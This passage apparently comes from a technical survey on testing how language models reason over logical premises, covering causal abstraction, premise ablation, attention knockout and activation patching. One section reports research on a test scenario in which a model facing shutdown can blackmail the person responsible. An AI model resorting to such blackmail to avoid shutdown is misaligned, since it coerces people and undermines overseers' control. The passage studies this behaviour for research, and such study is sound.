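Even a large indirect effect shows only that the model uses something stored in M. To test whether M stores B, researchers need to predict which answer a swap will produce. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers and a hypothesis that one location stores the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, the location should hold 9. If researchers copy that state into the first run, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. It would stay at 6 if the network ignored the location, and become 15 if the location held the sum of all three.

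This is an interchange intervention, which is another name for activation patching. The prompt that receives the state is the base, and the prompt that supplies it is the donor. For the five-premise problem, the hypothesis is a small algorithm:

B = P1 and P2

C = B and P3

After a swap, the answer should be "true" if B holds in the donor and P3 holds in the base. If P3 is missing from the base, no swap of B should produce "true".

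When every such prediction holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers map each variable in the algorithm to a set of the network's internal states. Intervening on those states and translating the result into the algorithm's terms must then give the same outcome as intervening on the algorithm itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates that a single mismatched swap is a counterexample to the abstraction. Trained networks rarely pass this test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

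Random swaps can inflate this score. If B is true in half of all prompts, half of all random swaps replace B with the same value and should change nothing. Swapping a state that the model ignores also changes nothing, so that state would match the algorithm on every one of these swaps. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call a pair of prompts impactful if the swap should change the output, and they used only impactful pairs to calculate success rates when comparing interventions with probes.

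Their main experiment used a tree-structured task. A model reads two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct algorithm compares matching words, then combines the results into comparisons of phrases, and so on up to the whole sentence. A fine-tuned BERT scored 88% on the hardest version of this task, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 46%. The researchers took 1,000 examples that a model answered correctly, swapped states between every ordered pair, a million in all, and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap matched the algorithm. For almost every phrase in the tree, BERT had a sizeable group, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller.

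Probes detected the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location the researchers examined in BERT, even after correcting for selectivity. Swaps at only a few of those locations affected the answer in the expected way. This is strong evidence that probes overstate where a model uses information, but weaker evidence that BERT follows the whole tree, because the researchers tested one intermediate phrase at a time. They did not test whether one phrase's state affected the answer through the next phrase up, as an edge between two intermediate conclusions would require.

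A flexible mapping from variables to states can also make the test succeed when the model doesn't compute those variables, much as a flexible probe can. B may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information, so *Finding Alignments* introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the state and swaps only some of the rotated coordinates. A rotation is a fairly restrictive map. Without any restriction, the test is uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under weak assumptions, an arbitrary nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm, and it reports interchange intervention accuracy above 80% in networks with random weights. A learned map for B should therefore be simple, and researchers should test it on new prompts and on an untrained copy of the model.

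### What three rival structures predict

Three structures can all answer "true" in the five-premise problem:

- In the chain, the model derives B from P1 and P2, then combines B with P3.
- In the star, P1, P2 and P3 each reach the answer without B, and the model checks there that all three fit together.
- In the surface shortcut, the model answers "true" whenever C appears to the right of "implies".

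The table gives the answer that each structure produces after an intervention. F is a letter that appears nowhere else in the prompt.

| Intervention | Chain | Star | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | true | true | true |
| P1 becomes "A is false" | false | false | true |
| P2 becomes "A implies F" | false | false | true |
| P3 becomes "F implies C" | false | false | true |
| P3 becomes "B implies F" | false | false | false |
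| P4 becomes "D is false" | true | true | true |
| Insert a state for B from a prompt where B is true | true | true | true |
| Insert a state for B from a prompt where B is false | false | true | true |
| P1 becomes "A is false", but the original state for B is restored | true | false | true |

Changing the prompt alone cannot separate the chain from the star, because both predict the same answer to every version of the problem. Separating them requires intervening on the state for B, either by inserting a false B or by restoring the original B after changing P1.

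Changing P1 or P2 distinguishes the star from the shortcut, but swapping B does not, since neither uses B. Changing P1 or inserting a false B distinguishes the chain from the shortcut.

Changing P3 to "B implies F" changes the answer, but it is a poor test because all three structures give "false". The change breaks the proof and also removes C from the right of "implies". Changing P3 to "F implies C" is a better test because it breaks the proof but keeps C on the right of "implies".

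Small transformers can solve logic problems without step-by-step inference, as in the star. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer model trained to decide whether ten short clauses, such as "x or not y", can all be true together. The model was right 99.76% of the time. Its first layer reads each clause separately, and its second layer combines them at the final position and checks possible assignments of true and false to the five variables. A person could solve the same problem by chaining implications from one clause to the next, but a gold tree drawn from that solution would include intermediate conclusions that the model's method doesn't use.

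Models can also mix these structures, for example by relying mostly on the chain and partly on the shortcut. Changing P1 may then never flip the answer, so researchers measure the logit difference, which would fall by less than in a pure chain.

### Two donors for the same state

Inserting a state from a donor prompt where B is false can change the answer for reasons unrelated to B. The state may carry the wording of the donor's different premises, or the patch may simply disrupt the model, much as random vectors sometimes changed answers in the steering experiments. A second donor, with different premises but the same value of B as the original prompt, controls for both.

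| Prompt | P1 | P2 | B | Answer to the base after the patch, under the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A is true | A implies B | true | true (no patch) |
| Same-B donor | G is true | G implies B | true | true |
| Different-B donor | G is false | G implies B | false | false |

The two donors differ from each other by one word, and both differ from the base in the letter that leads to B. For each donor d, researchers measure

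Δ(d) = Y(p, M(d)) − Y(p)

If the chain is correct, Δ should be close to zero for the same-B donor and close to the total effect of making B false for the different-B donor. If both donors change the answer, either the state carries something besides B that the model uses, or the patch itself disrupts the model. If neither donor changes it, the model may not use this state, or it may have another copy of B elsewhere.

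This paired-donor design combines two existing methods. Causal scrubbing, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe it, replaces states with others that agree on the variable in question and checks whether the model still performs well. This check alone cannot distinguish a state that carries B from one that the model ignores, so the design also uses an interchange intervention with an impactful pair, in which the donor should change the answer.

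In the table's donors, B is true exactly when the fact in P1 is true, so a state that merely passed on the truth of P1 could produce the same results. A harder pair starts from a base in which B is false because P1 is "A is false". In the donor, P1 is "A is true" but the rule is "G implies B", so B is still unproved. Under the chain, the answer stays "false". If the state passes on only the truth of A, and the model reads the rules from elsewhere, the patched model can conclude C and answers "true".

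Late in the prompt, the state might hold the answer instead of B. One test is to take the state from a donor in which B is true but P3 is "B implies F", and insert it into the original base. The answer stays "true" if the state carries B and changes to "false" if it carries the truth of C.

These tests cannot rule out one alternative, in which the state holds P1 and P2 separately and a later layer combines them. Every donor would then have the same effect as under the chain, because P1 and P2 together determine B. The tests would still show that P1 and P2 affect the answer through this state in the way B would, but not that the model has already inferred B there.

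### Order and contrast

With the premises in their original order, the state at the end of P2 cannot depend on P3, because a decoder position cannot attend to later tokens. If the recovered tree has no edge from P3 to B, a test at that position will always agree with the tree, so the agreement is not evidence that the tree is correct. An effect there would point to a bug in the code. To test the missing edge, researchers have to put P3 before P1 and P2 or measure B at a position after P3.

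The later position may be the better place to look. *A Implies B* reports that the main circuit in the models it studies becomes active mostly after they have read the question. A model like this might never form B at P2, the first position where it could, so a null result there would not rule out the chain.

The result also depends on what the altered prompt changes. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that detect a political leader or indicate that the answer should be a country, because the model uses them equally for both prompts.

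For P1, changing "A is true" to "A is false" tests whether the model uses the truth of the fact. Changing it to "G is true" tests whether the model connects the fact to the rule in P2. A model that only links statements sharing a letter would ignore the first change and respond to the second, so the first experiment would find no edge from P1 and the second would find a strong one. Both results would be correct for the change tested, so a causal tree should record which change produced each edge.

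## Removing premises from the prompt and steps from written reasoning

The simplest way to test a recovered tree is premise ablation, which means editing the premises in the prompt. If the tree includes P1 and leaves out P4, changing P1 should change the answer about C, but changing P4 should not. This test requires no access to the model's internal states. When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can also edit the sentences it has written.

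### How to ablate a premise

Start with a problem that the model answers correctly, then:

1. Delete, negate or replace one premise and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
2. Use a solver to work out the correct answer to the new prompt.
3. Run the model on both prompts and compute the change in the logit difference.
4. Make the same edit to a premise outside the proof, and subtract its effect.

The total effect of editing premise i is Y(pᵢ) − Y(p), where Y is the logit difference, as before, and pᵢ is the edited prompt.

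P1 is a fact, so its natural comparison is P4, also a fact. Suppose Y falls from +4 to −3 when P1 changes, and from +4 to +3 when P4 changes. The total effects are −7 and −1, so about 6 of the 7 points come from what P1 contributes to the problem, and the other point comes from the disturbance that editing any fact causes. P2 and P3 are rules, so their comparison is P5.

The solver can be a short program that starts from the facts and applies every rule whose conditions hold until nothing new follows. It is needed because the gold tree alone does not always determine the new answer. If the prompt also contained "D implies C", then C would still follow from P4 after P1 was gone, and a model that kept answering "true" would be right. (Removing premises from both proofs at once is a separate test.)

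Removing a premise can even make a statement true. One logic puzzle in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) has a rule that birds can fly unless they are abnormal, and another that wounded birds are abnormal. Colin is a bird and is wounded, so "Colin can fly" is false. Removing the sentence "Colin is wounded" makes it true.

### What each edit changes besides the premise

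| Edit | P1 becomes | Length and positions | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | prompt gets shorter, later text moves up | A appears once instead of twice |
| Negation | "A is false" | usually the same | adds the word "false", which is also an answer |
| Replacement | "G is true" | usually the same | adds a new letter, and A appears once |

Deleting a premise is the most literal test of whether the answer depends on it, but the premise deleted for comparison has to be in a similar position, because deleting P1 shifts every other premise while deleting P4 shifts only P5 and the question. These shifts average out if the order of the premises varies across prompts. Deletion also shortens the prompt, which makes it harder to patch states between it and the original later. Replacing the premise with a row of dots would preserve the length, but the model may react to the strange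 text.

Negating a premise works well for facts but badly for rules. In classical logic, "it is false that A implies B" means that A is true and B is false, so the negation adds information instead of just removing the rule. Replacing P2 with "A implies F" is cleaner.

Another problem arises in datasets that count every statement that cannot be proved as false. After a needed premise is removed, "false" is the correct answer, but the model may also answer "false" whenever it is unsure. Clark and colleagues trained one model only on questions whose answers could be looked up in the text. It learned to call everything false unless the text stated it, and scored 10.2% on questions that needed four steps of inference, where the correct answer was usually "true".

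The comparison edit helps, because a model that answers "false" after any disturbance will also answer "false" when P4 changes. Researchers can also ask whether C is false. The correct answer then changes from "false" to "true" when they remove P1, so a bias towards "false" makes the model less likely to give the expected answer. A third option is to allow the answer "unknown".

### RuleTaker's critical sentences

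Clark and colleagues ran a large early test of this kind. They trained RoBERTa, a transformer that reads text in both directions, to answer true-or-false questions about short theories in synthetic English, and called the trained models RuleTakers. The model they tested was trained on proofs up to five steps deep and correctly answered about 99% of questions about new theories.

They took 5,904 provable statements from theories without negation and deleted the sentences of each theory one at a time. The theories averaged about 19 sentences, so this produced 113,978 edited prompts. A sentence counted as critical if every proof of the statement used it. They could determine this exactly because they had recorded all the proofs when they generated the data.

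Deleting a critical sentence should change the answer from "true" to "false". For statements the model had originally judged correctly, the answer changed in 81% of these deletions (16,654 of 20,549). When the deleted sentence was not critical, the answer stayed "true" more than 99% of the time, so the model was not answering "false" to every altered theory. The training theories varied widely in length, so the shortened theories were not unusual inputs.

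For each statement, the researchers then compared the sentences whose deletion changed the answer with the critical sentences. Average precision was 98.7%, recall 86.9% and F1 92.4%, and the two sets matched exactly for over 70% of the statements. A sentence whose deletion changed the answer was almost always critical to the proof, but deleting some critical sentences left the answer unchanged.

In one failure, five sentences together prove that a squirrel is green, but only two of them changed the answer when deleted. Deleting one irrelevant rule also changed the answer.

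Clark and colleagues do not explain the missed changes, but their tests on hand-written rules about electrical circuits suggest a possible cause. On the largest rule set, the model trained on the deepest proofs scored only 76.7%, and nearly all its errors involved the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were not met. Deleting P1 creates the same situation, because C is still the conclusion of a rule but no longer follows. A model would make this mistake if it partly relied on the surface shortcut of answering "true" when C stands to the right of "implies".

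### Premises the model can do without

Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, found a much weaker dependence on the rules. Three small models, BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, solved every problem both before the edit and after a redundant rule was deleted, but only 25% to 29.5% after an essential rule was deleted. A problem counts as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly, so these scores should not be compared directly with RuleTaker's 81%.

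These problems all came from one template. The models may have learned which answers usually go with it and given them whether or not the rule was there. A model that did this would also get a perfect score on the redundant-deletion test. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, scored 78.9% before any edit and 81.8% after essential deletions. Its figures seem to count single questions, so they are not comparable with those of the small models.

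A model may also have learned the missing premise in training. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which a solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. No solver program exists for these puzzles, so the researchers estimated each example's importance by counting the questions that involve a word found only in that example. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one example whose deletion would make a question unanswerable.

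Three frontier models received the puzzles with such an example deleted, along with an instruction to abstain if they had too little information. They rarely abstained and often still answered correctly. They may have known the language, memorised the published puzzle, or worked out the missing word from related forms. An unchanged answer after the deletion therefore does not show that the model ignores the example when it is present. Using made-up letters and names, as in the five-premise problem, avoids most of this difficulty because the model cannot know from training whether A is true.

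### Which premises, but not which route

Even a perfect result in these tests shows only that the answer depends on the right premises, the leaves of the proof tree. In one RuleTaker problem, the lion is red, red things are young, the lion is cold, and anything cold and young visits the rabbit. Deleting any of these four sentences changed the model's answer to whether the lion visits the rabbit, as it should. But this doesn't show whether the model worked out that the lion is young and then used that fact, or checked all four sentences together at the end.

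The chain and the star arrange the premises differently but give the same answer to every version of the prompt. Premise ablation can therefore test whether a probe has selected the right premises, but not whether it has arranged them correctly. It could check MechanisticProbe's useful-or-useless labels, but not its predicted heights.

Suppose a model writes "B is true" in its reasoning before answering. Researchers can change P1 to "A is false", keep the written sentence, and let the model finish. The model will answer "true" if it works from the written B and "false" if it goes back to the premises. This is the text equivalent of restoring the original state for B after changing P1.

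Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, ran this kind of experiment with hints instead of premises. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and one piece of reasoning for each that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

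The model chose the hinted answer more often as more sentences of the written reasoning were kept, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint therefore influenced the answer through the written text, even though no sentence stated the hint. A premise could likewise act through small effects on many steps, instead of through one intermediate conclusion that a tree would show.

### Deleting a step and regenerating the next

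Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, built a benchmark of dependencies between written steps. They treat each sentence as a step. Let q be the question, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ the steps so far, and M the function that returns the model's next step. Then step t depends on an earlier step c if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

where ≉ means that the two outputs differ in meaning. All the steps between c and t stay as they were. There must be at least one, because a model that loses its very last sentence will simply write it again.

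The researchers applied this to reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school maths problems. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the result. Another language model rated how similar the old and new steps were from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or below as a dependency and 8 or above as no dependency, and excluded ratings in between.

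They then turned 50 of the results into multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target step, marked four earlier steps, and asked which one of the four would change the target if it were missing. As a hint, participants also saw how the changed target step would begin. The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

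This is good evidence that people cannot tell from the text what a model will write next if a sentence is missing. It is weaker evidence that they misread the logic, because the benchmark's dependencies are often not logical. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model starts to plan instead of listing the numbers.

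Deleting the step that restates the problem has little effect because the length of a sprint is still in the prompt. In a premise tree, the target step would depend on the prompt's statement about the sprints and not on the "Hmm" sentence.

A changed step can also lead to the same result. In another question, the target sentence is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." Without an earlier step, the model begins "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25…", a different way to reach 4. The benchmark counts this as a dependency because the sentence changed. A test of premise dependencies would have to compare the conclusions instead, preferably with a solver.

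Always choosing the most probable token is also a problem because a tiny effect can change the text when two continuations are almost equally likely, while a much larger effect can leave it unchanged when the original continuation was far more likely than the others.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this threshold by measuring probabilities. They leave the whole text in place and stop all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. This is a coarse form of attention knockout. At each later token, they measure how far the model's predictions have moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. The effect of sentence i on sentence j is

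E(i → j) = mean over tokens t in sentence j of log KLₜ

where KLₜ is the divergence at token t between the predictions with and without access to sentence i.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on ten hard maths problems. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposes 20, because each of the five digits takes four bits. Later it converts the number to decimal and gets 19, which is correct because the first digit needs only three bits. The scores linked the sentence where the model decides to recheck its first answer to the one where it notices the discrepancy, and to the explanation that leading zeros don't count. These links make sense, but the researchers picked them out in a single case study and call the pattern tentative.

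They describe the measure as the direct effect of one sentence, i, on a later sentence, j. The effect is direct only at the level of the text, where no words change. The sentences between i and j also lose access to i, so their internal states change, and j can still attend to them. The measure therefore includes indirect effects through these states. It can also miss information from i that the later sentences already repeat in words.

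The researchers checked the scores against a second measure based on resampling. They let the model continue 100 times from just before sentence i and 100 times from just after it, then compared how often something like sentence j appeared when sentence i was present and when a sentence with a different meaning replaced it. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given the noise in resampling and the difference between direct and total effects. The correlation suggests that both measures detect something real, but it is too low to use one measure to confirm a particular link between two sentences found by the other.

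The scores also agreed poorly with the structure of the text when *ReasoningFlow* (2026) used them to predict which steps were connected in an annotation of QwQ-32B's reasoning on competition maths problems. This is consistent with the human results of Levy and colleagues. It does not show whether the scores or the annotation is closer to the model's computation, because the scores come from blocking all attention to a sentence, which gives the model an input unlike any it saw in training.

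### What regenerated text adds and hides

The three measures differ mainly in how much of the later text they allow to change.

| Measure | Intervention | Later text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal (Levy and colleagues) | delete a sentence | only the target is rewritten | whether its meaning changes |
| Attention suppression (Bogdan and colleagues) | block attention to a sentence | all fixed | change in token probabilities |
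| Resampling (Bogdan and colleagues) | replace a sentence | all rewritten | change in how often a sentence or answer occurs |

Suppose a model writes "B is true", then "B implies C, so C is true", and then answers. If researchers delete the first sentence and keep the second, the answer will probably stay the same, because the second sentence already states the conclusion. If they let the model rewrite everything after the deletion, it can derive B again from P1 and P2, which are still in the prompt, and reach the same answer. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use the first sentence.

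Rewriting captures effects that fixed text leaves out. In the binary-digits problem, the model's chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily until the 13th sentence, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. When the researchers instead forced an answer immediately after that sentence, they saw no benefit, because the sentence helped by leading the model to write out the conversion, which it had not yet done.

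Macar and colleagues measured how often removed content comes back. They replace a sentence, look for a similar one in the new continuation, replace that too, and repeat until the content no longer appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then recompute the sentence's importance using only continuations from which its content is entirely absent:

importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = KL[ p(A′ | no later sentence resembles Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

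Here A is the outcome with the sentence present and A′ the outcome after its removal.

They applied this to a scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant, learns that it will be shut down, and can blackmail the person responsible. With ordinary resampling, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. When they excluded continuations in which the removed content reappeared, sentences that set out a plan appeared more important than the others, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003).

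Ordinary resampling probably hid some of the plans' effect, because the model wrote the plans again. But the filter can also exaggerate an effect. A continuation that avoids blackmail for some other reason doesn't need a blackmail plan, so continuations without a plan will contain less blackmail even if the removed sentence had no effect. Similarly, if "B is true" were removed, keeping only continuations that never mention B would favour those in which the model failed to solve the problem.

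Researchers can also insert their own sentences instead of deleting one, but the model may respond differently to text it did not generate. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. In the blackmail scenario, the model's next few words did not reflect the inserted sentence 24.5% of the time when it was handwritten, and 11.4% of the time when the model itself had produced it at that point. On maths problems the pattern was reversed, with 9.2% for handwritten sentences and 32.3% for the model's own. Handwritten text can therefore make a dependency look weaker or stronger, so a handwritten "B is false" needs a control, such as a handwritten "E is false" in the same place.

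### Patching the reasoning tokens

The final approach leaves the text alone and replaces the internal states at the reasoning tokens. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, take these states from a run on a prompt without the reasoning, and measure how far the log-probability of the reference answer falls. As a placebo, they patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. If the two drops are Δ_reasoning and Δ_placebo, with any rise counted as zero, the score for a layer is

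CMI = max(0, Δ_reasoning − Δ_placebo) / (Δ_reasoning + Δ_placebo)

The chain-of-thought mediation index (CMI) is set to zero when both drops are tiny, and a minimum denominator keeps small drops from inflating it.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average over layers was low for all eleven models. The highest was 0.123, for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was trained to reason, scored 0.082, while the much larger Phi-4 scored 0.0065 and Qwen3-4B scored zero. The researchers conclude that models can produce plausible reasoning yet largely bypass it.

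The placebo is a good idea, but the experiment does not support that conclusion. On StrategyQA, the "reasoning" consists of facts and sub-questions from the dataset, which the models did not write. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the prompts contain no reasoning except the phrase "Let's think step by step", so the scores near zero are unsurprising. Two of the eleven models have identical rows in the results, which looks like a copying error, and each StrategyQA score comes from only 20 questions.

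The patch can also insert states that contain the answer, because it copies states between the same token positions in the two prompts, and the shorter prompt gives the final answer where the longer one begins its reasoning. This may raise the answer's probability, and the formula counts a rise as no effect. The placebo is also weak because both prompts open with the same question. In a decoder, the states at those positions are identical in the two runs, so patching them changes nothing.

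The researchers point out that a low score at one layer does not necessarily mean bypass, because the model may already have moved the information to other positions. Some of their scores are much higher. DialoGPT-large, an older model, was the only one they tested on 20 grade-school maths problems with written solutions. Its scores on these ranged from zero, on five problems, to 0.868.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, handled token positions more carefully. They asked three small versions of DeepSeek-R1 pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They padded the reasoning and answers to equal lengths so that the tokens lined up, then patched the single token near the end of the reasoning that states the answer. This moved the logit difference by up to about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no effect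 and 1 means that the answer has fully switched.

The effect faded in later layers, just as patches at the final answer tokens began to work. This suggests that the middle layers carry information from the reasoning to the answer. Patching the reasoning tokens in a late layer would therefore have little effect, even if the model had used them. The models clearly read what they have written, but the patched token already contained the answer, so they could have copied it from the last line of the reasoning, whether or not they had used the earlier steps.

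## Patching activations to find where a premise is used

Editing P1 can show that the answer depends on it, but not which internal states carry that dependence. Activation patching changes an internal state while the prompt stays the same. If researchers find a state between P1 and the answer, they can test whether it represents B. This test distinguishes the chain, in which the model derives B first, from the star, in which each premise affects the answer separately.

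### The procedure

Patching uses two prompts, the original p and an altered p′, which differ in one premise. Either can be the donor, with the other as the base.

1. Write the two prompts so that they split into the same number of tokens, with every premise at the same positions in both. "A is true" and "A is false" usually meet this condition.
2. Keep only pairs where the model answers both prompts correctly.
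3. Run the model on the donor and store its states, such as the residual stream at every position after every layer, or the output of every attention head.
4. Run the model on the base, overwrite one state with the stored one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Record the logit difference Y, then repeat for the other states.

When the altered prompt is the donor, the normalised effect of a state M is

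effect = [Y(p, M(p′)) − Y(p)] / [Y(p′) − Y(p)]

The numerator is the change the patch causes, and the denominator is the total effect of editing the premise. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing. A score of 1 means replacing this one state had the same effect as editing the premise. A score is negative when the patch pushes the model further towards its original answer.

*A Implies B* uses this formula, usually on 60 pairs of prompts, and averages the logit differences before dividing. Averaging first stops a pair with a tiny total effect from dominating the result, but hides variation between pairs. A score of 0.5 could mean that the patch had half the full effect on every pair, or the full effect on half of them.

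### An example with invented logits

Suppose that on the original five-premise prompt, a model gives "true" a logit of 9.0 and "false" a logit of 5.0, so Y is +4. With P1 changed to "A is false", the logits are 5.5 and 8.5, so Y is −3. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Researchers run the original prompt again, but overwrite the residual stream at the last token of P2, after layer 8, with the state from the altered run. The logits become 6.2 and 7.8, so Y is −1.6:

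effect = (−1.6 − 4) / (−3 − 4) = 0.8

Patching this one state therefore reproduces 80% of the effect of editing P1. P2 has the same wording in both prompts, so the state there can differ only because the model has moved information from P1 to P2.

Repeating the patch at other layers and positions might give these effects for a 24-layer model that follows the chain:

| State taken | Changed word in P1 | End of P2 | End of P3 | Last position |
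|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 16 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After layer 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The top and bottom rows would look the same for any model, so only the rows in between can show the route from the changed word to the answer. Before layer 1, patching the changed word amounts to editing the prompt, and patching any other position changes nothing because it holds the same word in both runs. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the last position alone. In a star, the effect would stay in P1's column until it moved to the last position, and the columns for P2 and P3 would stay near zero.

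An effect of 0.8 at the end of P2 does not show that the state there holds B, since that state might only pass on the truth of A. The paired-donor design can help distinguish these two possibilities.

### Restoring a state and corrupting it

The example above used noising. For denoising, the reverse procedure, the normalised effect is

effect = [Y(p′, M(p)) − Y(p′)] / [Y(p) − Y(p′)]

Suppose restoring the state at the end of P2 gives logits of 7.1 and 6.6, so Y rises from −3 to +0.5. The effect is 3.5/7, or 0.5. Corrupting the state removes most of the support for "true", but restoring it brings back only half. This could happen if P1 also affected the answer by another route and the answer depended on both routes agreeing.

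A high denoising score late in the network is weak evidence about the earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Corrupting either component breaks the completion, but restoring the neuron alone repairs it, because the restored value was computed from the head's output. In the five-premise problem, restoring a state that carries C would bring back the answer "true" whether or not the model had formed B.

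Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes to the prompt when searching for the relevant components. To confirm a proposed set, they recommend using prompts that vary everything the hypothesis covers, corrupting all the components outside the set, and checking that the behaviour remains.

### Four groups of heads that select a premise

*A Implies B* applies both kinds of test to Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, two pretrained language models. A typical problem has two rules and three facts:

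- Rules: "A or B implies C" and "D implies E".
- Facts: A and D are true, and B is false.
- Question: whether C is true.

After four or six worked examples, the model writes a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, here "A is true". The researchers measured only the first token of this proof, "A". To produce it, the model has to find the rule whose conclusion is C, then the fact that satisfies that rule. Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time, and Mistral-7B about 70%.

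The experiment therefore measures which premise the model chooses, not the truth value it gives C. These problems also need no intermediate conclusion, because a single rule leads from the facts to the answer. The experiment can show how a model selects useful premises, which MechanisticProbe's first classifier is meant to read, but not whether the model would derive an intermediate conclusion like B.

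The researchers used three contrasts:

- Question: C becomes E, so the first token changes from A to D.
- Rule order: the two rules trade places, and the first token stays the same.
- Fact values: A becomes false and B becomes true, so the first token changes from A to B.

They also patched the query, keys and values of each head separately. The query and keys determine where a head attends, and the values determine what it copies from there. With the question contrast, they found 13 important heads in Gemma-2-9B and sorted them into four families. The attention figures in the table describe one head from each family.

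| Family | Heads | Part that matters | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | query | from the letter in the question to the same letter in its rule (over 85%) |
| Rule-mover | 3 | value | from the last position to the letter in the question (about 50%) |
| Fact-processing | 4 | query | from the last position to the correct fact (about 60%) |
| Decision | 2 | query | from the last position to the correct answer token (about 80%) |

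The rule-mover heads show why it helps to patch the parts of a head separately. They attend to the question whichever letter it contains, so changing their queries has little effect. But the information they copy from the question depends on which rule the earlier heads found, so changing their values has a large effect.

Patching keys had almost no effect in the question contrast. This is unsurprising, since the rules and facts come before the question and their keys are identical in both runs. The rule-order contrast fills this gap. Inserting only the keys from the prompt with swapped rules should make the rule-locating heads attend to the wrong rule, and the logit difference did fall most for the keys that these heads use. (The normalised formula does not work here. Both prompts have the same answer, so there is no total effect to divide by.)

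The fact-value contrast gave the clearest result in Mistral-7B. Only one set of keys in the facts section, used by two of the fact-processing heads, had a large effect, scoring about 0.34. The decision heads' keys had little effect, but one decision head's query at the last position scored about 0.28. This suggests that the decision heads receive the truth values from other heads instead of reading them directly. In Gemma-2-9B, the highest-scoring keys included those of two fact-processing heads and some used by heads outside the 13.

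### Keeping only thirteen heads

To test whether the 13 heads are sufficient, the researchers ran the model on one prompt and fixed the outputs of all the other heads, from the question onwards, to their values on the prompt with the other question. They then divided the resulting logit difference by the normal one. A ratio of 1 means the model favours the right token as strongly as usual, and −1 means it favours the other question's token just as strongly.

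| Heads that run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-mover | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The 13 heads preserve 94% of Gemma's logit difference. The paper concludes that every family is critical, because almost none of the effect remains when any one is dropped. This is convincing for the rule-locating and decision heads, but less so for the fact-processing heads. The scale starts at −1, and without the four fact-processing heads Gemma still covers about 60% of the distance from −1 to 0.94. Either other heads must perform part of the same function, or the decision heads can work partly without the fact-processing heads.

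The test also leaves the MLPs running and reuses everything the model computed before the question. The 13 heads are therefore sufficient to make the answer follow the question, but not a complete account of how the model solves the problem.

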